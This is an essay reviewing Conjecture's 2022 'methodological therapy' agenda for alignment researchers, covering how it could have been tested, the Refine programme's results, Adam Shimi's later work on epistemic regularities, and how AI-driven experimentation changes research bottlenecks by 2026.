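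Shimi hadn't thought of this and promised to look out for opportunities, but expected it to be less efficient than studying history, where hindsight usually shows whether a method succeeded. Hindsight is an advantage, but a therapist can ask a living researcher follow-up questions and hear about failed projects that no historian will write up.

### What a fair test would have measured

The same commenter expected any change of method to cause friction early on. This makes the therapy hard to test, because a speedup can be credited to the therapy while a slowdown can be dismissed as the expected friction. The commenter also suggested trying to predict such side effects. That would help, because if the therapist writes down beforehand which parts of the work will suffer and for how long, the results can show that the prediction was wrong.

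A simple before-and-after comparison could have misled the team, whether it started with established researchers, as Shimi wanted, or with newcomers, as the commenter preferred. People are more likely to accept help when they are stuck, and many of them would have recovered without it.

Most of the benefit of methodological therapy may come from having an unhurried conversation about one's work. To find out how much the history and philosophy of science add, Conjecture could have randomly assigned half the volunteers to therapy and given the others the same number of hours with a thoughtful colleague who had no background in those subjects.

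Before the first session, each researcher would write down their aim, their next steps and any alternatives they had already rejected. A few months later, the team could check three things:

- whether the researcher's plans had changed
- whether they had learned what they wanted to know, and at what cost
- how outside judges rated the work, without knowing who had received the therapy

The team would also have needed to record abandoned projects and lost time. With three people running it and perhaps a dozen researchers taking part, such a trial could have detected only a large effect on the quality of research. It might still have shown whether pointing out a habit changes what a researcher does next. Pointing out a habit must have this effect for a small amount of the agenda's therapy to be useful.

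Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that most attempts to reform scientific method suffer from mistakes and over-generalizations similar to the ones they are meant to fix. Methodological therapy could have the same problem, since assuming that a proof is unnecessary can become as much of a habit as assuming that one is always needed.

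### Does philosophy of science help scientists?

A commenter raised a more general doubt in 2021, in response to a discussion between the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about alignment. The commenter argued that agreeing on very high-level principles before doing the concrete work has a very poor track record, and that philosophy of science has done very little to improve how science works. In almost every field, the commenter said, people make progress by grappling with many specific problems until they develop good intuitions. The commenter also asked why, if epistemology is so useful, epistemologists aren't making breakthroughs in many other fields.

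The respondent thought this was the wrong comparison, because philosophers rarely help a science from outside, while scientists who think about epistemology for practical reasons have a good record. On this account, such thinking started the scientific revolution and remained common among scientists until the early twentieth century. The respondent asked the doubter for evidence against this history, since the doubter knew the subject better.

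This defence supports the part of the agenda that asks researchers to examine their own methods, but it gives less reason to expect much from a separate team of epistemologists. It also does not show that the reflection caused the progress, because the same scientists were working on specific problems the whole time.

The doubter conceded that people learn less from grappling with problems in alignment than in other fields, because they don't get signals when they are going in the wrong direction. In 2022, this was the strongest reason to try something like methodological therapy. It is a weaker reason now that experiments on capable models can provide some of those signals.

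*There is no royal road to alignment* describes how its author had been asking everyone they met how to speed up scientific research. The best answer seemed to be the most trivial one, to do more empirical work, build more models and test them. The author had hoped epistemology would help with alignment, but came to see this as wishing for a shortcut. A reader was more hopeful, arguing that most assumptions in a young field are unstated and wrong, and that philosophy at its best is good at uncovering them.

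The advice to do more empirical work is good, but a researcher who follows it still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a therapist could help with that.

The former physicist instead concluded from the pressure to publish that good epistemic practice depends above all on not having competing incentives. If so, employers and funders could do more to improve researchers' methods than any methodological therapist could.

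## What happened after the agenda was published?

Conjecture published the agenda on 22 September 2022 and planned to try the therapy first on its own interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine. No report of that trial has turned up. It isn't mentioned in the titles and summaries in Conjecture's list of articles from April 2022 to February 2024, or in the titles of Shimi's posts under LessWrong's *History & Philosophy of Science* tag. The trial may still have taken place, since a team of three could easily have held some conversations with colleagues without writing them up.

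### Conjecture's verdict

Two months after publishing the agenda, Conjecture reviewed all its work in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). It credited the epistemology team with clarifying the company's strategy and taking on questions that few others were asking. But it concluded that the work so far had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it", meaning the team had described the difficulty of alignment without making progress on it.

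Conjecture was about as critical of its other teams. It said that most of its efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment, and it called the practical value of its main interpretability paper negligible. Its criticism of the epistemology team covers the team's work as a whole, and the retrospective never mentions methodological therapy or a trial of it.

The interpretability team did change how it worked, however. Conjecture was moving from long, deep projects to much shorter cycles of trying something and reacting to the result. It reported that the interpretability researchers had learned more in the last two months than in the first six, and those two months began almost exactly when the agenda came out. Conversations with the epistemology team might have helped, but Conjecture credited the shorter cycles and did not suggest that methodological therapy had prompted them.

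Conjecture wanted to stop polishing its work too much, which it had done partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. Discovering this didn't require the history of science, and it fits the former physicist's view that incentives shape how people do research more than anything else does.

Some of the work that followed resembled the exploratory experiments that Steinle describes. In January 2023 Conjecture began a series on basic facts about the internals of language models. Conjecture wanted to point out interesting things nobody had explained, and it presented the series as an example of its faster style of work.

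### Refine

Shimi reported on the other trial group in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), which came out the day after the retrospective. Refine was meant to produce conceptual alignment researchers with radically different agendas of their own, as opposed to newcomers who follow established approaches. Five people took part. At the end:

- two were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from existing approaches
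- one was still working out a research idea
- one had found a neglected way to help the field grow
- one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment

Shimi scored Refine 0 out of 5 on its original target. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them had become more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but other researchers were more critical, and some participants had already been working in the field. In the leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Their answers are encouraging, but they had just been through a supportive programme together and were guessing about what they would otherwise have done.

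Shimi gave several reasons why Refine missed its goal. It had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant also needed to improve at least one ability that independent work requires, such as generating ideas or tolerating the emotional and material strain.

The programme had consisted mostly of feedback on ideas and discussions of two pieces of Shimi's work, the six assumptions and a model of what makes alignment hard. Shimi now thought it should have started with explicit exercises, a broad survey of existing research and an attempt to find as many flaws as possible in people's models of alignment.

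This description is the best evidence of what happened to the therapy at Refine, and it doesn't mention any therapy. Discussing the six assumptions is related to therapy, since it makes people question what their methods depend on. But everyone discussed the same list, whereas a therapist would have tried to find out which habits each participant had. The timing was also poor for a trial. The cohort finished a few weeks before Shimi's report of 24 November, so little more than the last few weeks of the programme remained when the agenda came out.

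Refine therefore tested an incubator rather than methodological therapy, so the productivity gains are hardly evidence for the therapy. The score of 0 out of 5 is hardly evidence against it either, because Refine aimed to produce new agendas and the therapy was meant to help people do research faster.

A later forum commenter thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly. The commenter argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a genuinely new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. They also thought Refine was much too short, but that a longer programme would have to be very good to justify the time it took from its participants. Another person in the discussion suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. That seems a fairer measure for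 a programme of this length, and the favourable comments Shimi collected suggest that Refine might have done reasonably well on it.

Shimi decided not to run another cohort of Refine. Doing it properly would take more effort, and other programmes had appeared since Shimi conceived of it. One was MATS, then called SERI MATS, in which newcomers work with a mentor. Shimi had also come to distrust the goal of training new researchers, because it leaves the hardest question, what has to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi thought the epistemology team had a promising and neglected approach to that question and wanted to concentrate on it.

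Some of the team's ideas may have spread through MATS. Shimi told a reader that the organisers had received some of them, including the importance of productive mistakes and a short reading list on how messy scientific progress has usually been, and were supposed to build them into a future programme. Shimi remarked that the emphasis on productive mistakes is slightly at odds with learning from a mentor. A participant in the MATS pilot replied that later rounds had become more like apprenticeships, so the programme may have moved away from Shimi's approach. It isn't clear whether the organisers ever used the material.

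### The promised posts

The agenda listed three historical posts as "soon to come", on Michael Faraday's discoveries, the history of thermometry and how complexity theorists gather evidence. These would have given readers the details behind the agenda's very short cases.

The third seems to have appeared in December 2022 as Shimi's *Proof as mere strong evidence* (2022). Shimi argues that proofs don't deserve a special status. Most published proofs are high-level explanations that nobody has worked out in full logical detail, and some turn out to be wrong even after peer review. If a proof is just strong evidence, researchers can do without one when they have enough other evidence. Complexity theorists already rely on other evidence because their conjectures are extremely hard to prove.

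Shimi also warned readers not to overrate such evidence. For example, people often argue that P does not equal NP because 50 years of attempts to find a fast algorithm have failed. Shimi replied that these failures are strong evidence only if people are good at finding fast algorithms, and that this is far from obvious in such a young field.

One commenter objected that nothing else in mathematics comes close to the strength of a proof. Another thought that even a completely formal proof can leave doubt, because its definitions may misstate the question people originally cared about. This matters especially in alignment, where a researcher could prove a theorem about "safe" systems using a definition of safety that leaves out the real danger. A third commenter pointed out that people can also learn from a proof why something is true. Shimi agreed, and said the argument applied only to people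 who want a proof for the certainty it gives.

Three days before that post, Shimi had published a short essay on what formalizing is good for, based on a passage in Bachelard about non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid's geometry fits everyday experience so well that people took it for a property of the world. Formalizing helped them escape this habit of thought by making them set their intuitions aside. The agenda, however, had treated formalizing as one of four demanding activities that were optional. A therapist who talked researchers out of it could be taking away something they need.

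The posts on Faraday and thermometry don't seem to have appeared. The closest thing to the thermometry post is Shimi's *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation* (2024), which tells readers to read all of Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* because a summary can't convey how such research feels.

Shimi returned to Faraday in a forum discussion about where new scientific ideas come from. A reader suggested that Faraday might have got the idea of lines of force from the contour lines on maps. Shimi thought they more likely came from Faraday's own visual way of working, and quoted Steinle's study of his laboratory notebooks. In the notebooks, Faraday made no drawings of his apparatus but repeatedly sketched his results, switching between side and top views, and built up his abstractions step by step from the sketches. This is much more useful to a researcher than being told that Faraday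 managed without mathematics, because it describes something they could try.

In January 2023 Shimi published posts on special relativity and on phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. Replying to a question about phlogiston, Shimi cited Chang's argument that when chemists dropped it, they lost their explanation of why metals have so much in common, and had no good replacement until the theory of electrons. The case illustrates the agenda's fifth framing question, about the purpose an existing habit serves, because it shows that even a change that is clearly right overall can discard a good explanation.

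### What became of the team

Conjecture said in its retrospective that limited funding required it to focus on a single agenda, which would include epistemology, interpretability, research tools and the study of language models. In February 2023 it announced Cognitive Emulation as its new primary safety proposal and research direction. The aim was to build systems whose limits people can predict, which it considered far simpler than building an aligned general intelligence directly.

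Cognitive Emulation resembles one of Shimi's earlier suggestions for dealing with the missing bounds, which was to enforce a limit on the AI. But Cognitive Emulation is a plan for building AI, and it doesn't involve improving the methods of researchers elsewhere.

Conjecture doesn't seem to have announced an end to the epistemology team. The company's listed articles from later in 2023 include proposals for a British government taskforce and for an international consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI. Shimi's forum profile, in a version from the autumn of 2024 or later, still lists Conjecture as an employer and "epistemologist" as an occupation. It is less clear what Teixeira and Clothiaux did next. There is no more evidence of the planned extension of the therapy to more researchers, newcomers and field-builders than there is of the trial.

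### From habits to regularities

Shimi kept working on the underlying question of why a method succeeds in one place and fails in another. In 2022, Shimi had argued in *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* that physicists succeed partly because their problems are easy. Shimi developed this into a general model in an essay dated 31 August 2024.

The essay starts from the premise that the world is complex and humans are not that smart. People can't work out everything that affects most problems, yet they build bridges and cook good meals. They can do this because the world contains what Shimi calls epistemic regularities, structures that let people take shortcuts and still succeed. A cook can ignore an onion's microscopic changes because the changes that matter are easy to see, smell and taste.

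Shimi lists several regularities that physicists can usually count on. The last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Regularity | What it lets physicists do | Where Shimi thinks it fails | In alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull functions | Guess a simple formula and usually be right | Neural networks with billions of parameters | Fails for the same networks |
| Interchangeability | Let one specimen stand for another | Social life, because people differ | Doubtful, since a model may behave differently after more training |
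| Stable phenomena | Experiment without permanently changing the thing studied | Medicine, where treatments can make diseases mutate | Holds if researchers keep an unchanged copy of the model |
| Independence from models | Publish a theory without affecting what it describes | Psychology and economics, because people react to theories about them | Doubtful, since developers may train later models on research about earlier ones |

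So a researcher who wants to borrow a method should first ask whether the new problem has the regularities that the method depends on. This is a better answer to the worry about copying physics than the one the agenda gave. People can also create regularities. For example, the designers of programming languages restrict what programmers can write so that software can check programs before they run. Alignment researchers might similarly be able to build AI systems that are easier to study.

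Shimi's interests shifted again a few weeks later. Shimi renamed the blog "For Methods", a reply to Feyerabend's *Against Method*. The change apparently happened between 22 September and 9 October 2024, since the blog's web address changed between posts on those dates. Shimi explained that the blog was now about methods themselves, in crafts, games and the arts as much as in science, and that epistemology was one way to explain them. The first topic was how biologists, linguists and scholars of old manuscripts all reconstruct family trees.

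Shimi's *A Methodologist's Apology*, written after the change of name, sets out the fullest version of the idea and explains how it draws on the work of the philosopher Mark Wilson. In *Physics Avoidance* (2017), Wilson asks how creatures with small brains can solve even basic physics problems when the direct calculation is usually far too long. He answers that they find ways around it, which he calls physics avoidance. This works only where there are "descriptive opportunities", situations that a few quantities describe well enough to make a useful calculation feasible. For instance, someone modelling steel can use a different simple description at each scale and then link the descriptions.

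The essay also borrows the term "citrus advice" from the software engineer Jimmy Koppel. In the eighteenth century, eating citrus was good advice for preventing scurvy, but nobody knew why it worked. People later switched from lemons to limes, and sailors on polar voyages fell ill again. Boiling the juice or keeping it in copper also ruined its effect. Once people knew about vitamin C, they no longer needed a long list of exceptions to the advice.

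The agenda's historical cases seem to describe what worked without explaining why. Einstein did manage without new experiments, but an alignment researcher can't judge whether they can do the same without knowing what made it possible for him.

It is also too easy to decide, after a method has succeeded, that a regularity must have been behind it. The idea of regularities is useful only when someone can identify the regularity before trying the method. Shimi admits to being far from a full theory, and wrote in the 2024 essay that the biggest missing piece was a detailed catalogue of known regularities.

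Between 2022 and 2024, Shimi's focus shifted from researchers' mental habits to mainly what the world has to be like for a method to work. A methodological therapist would need to know both, but the later essays don't return to the interviews or describe sessions with alignment researchers. The *Apology* says that alignment has made "next to no progress in ten years".

### The same bottlenecks in 2026

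AI now does much of the experimenting and proving that Conjecture's interviewees found demanding. It should help most where people have specified exactly what they want, such as a theorem to prove or a score to improve.

For example, someone who wants AI agents to make a model less deceptive first has to decide what counts as deception and how to measure it. The imaginary researcher with the disobedient language model was stuck at that stage.

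Researchers also have to choose which ideas to pursue. A model that carries out research well may still be poor at judging which research is worth doing. If it learned its judgement from experts who share a cached methodology, it could come to rely on that methodology too.

Cheaper experiments may not help conceptual researchers much in deciding which ideas deserve attention, because many of their ideas concern systems that don't exist yet. They have to judge those ideas by argument.

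Now that experiments and proofs take less time, relying on a cached methodology also has different consequences. A researcher who insists on proving everything may lose an afternoon to the habit, where they used to lose months. But someone who hasn't worked out what they are trying to learn can now have AI agents run hundreds of experiments on the wrong question, and will then have to read the results. The agenda's first framing question, about what the researcher is trying to accomplish, is therefore more useful than it was in 2022, while help with avoiding a difficult proof is less useful.
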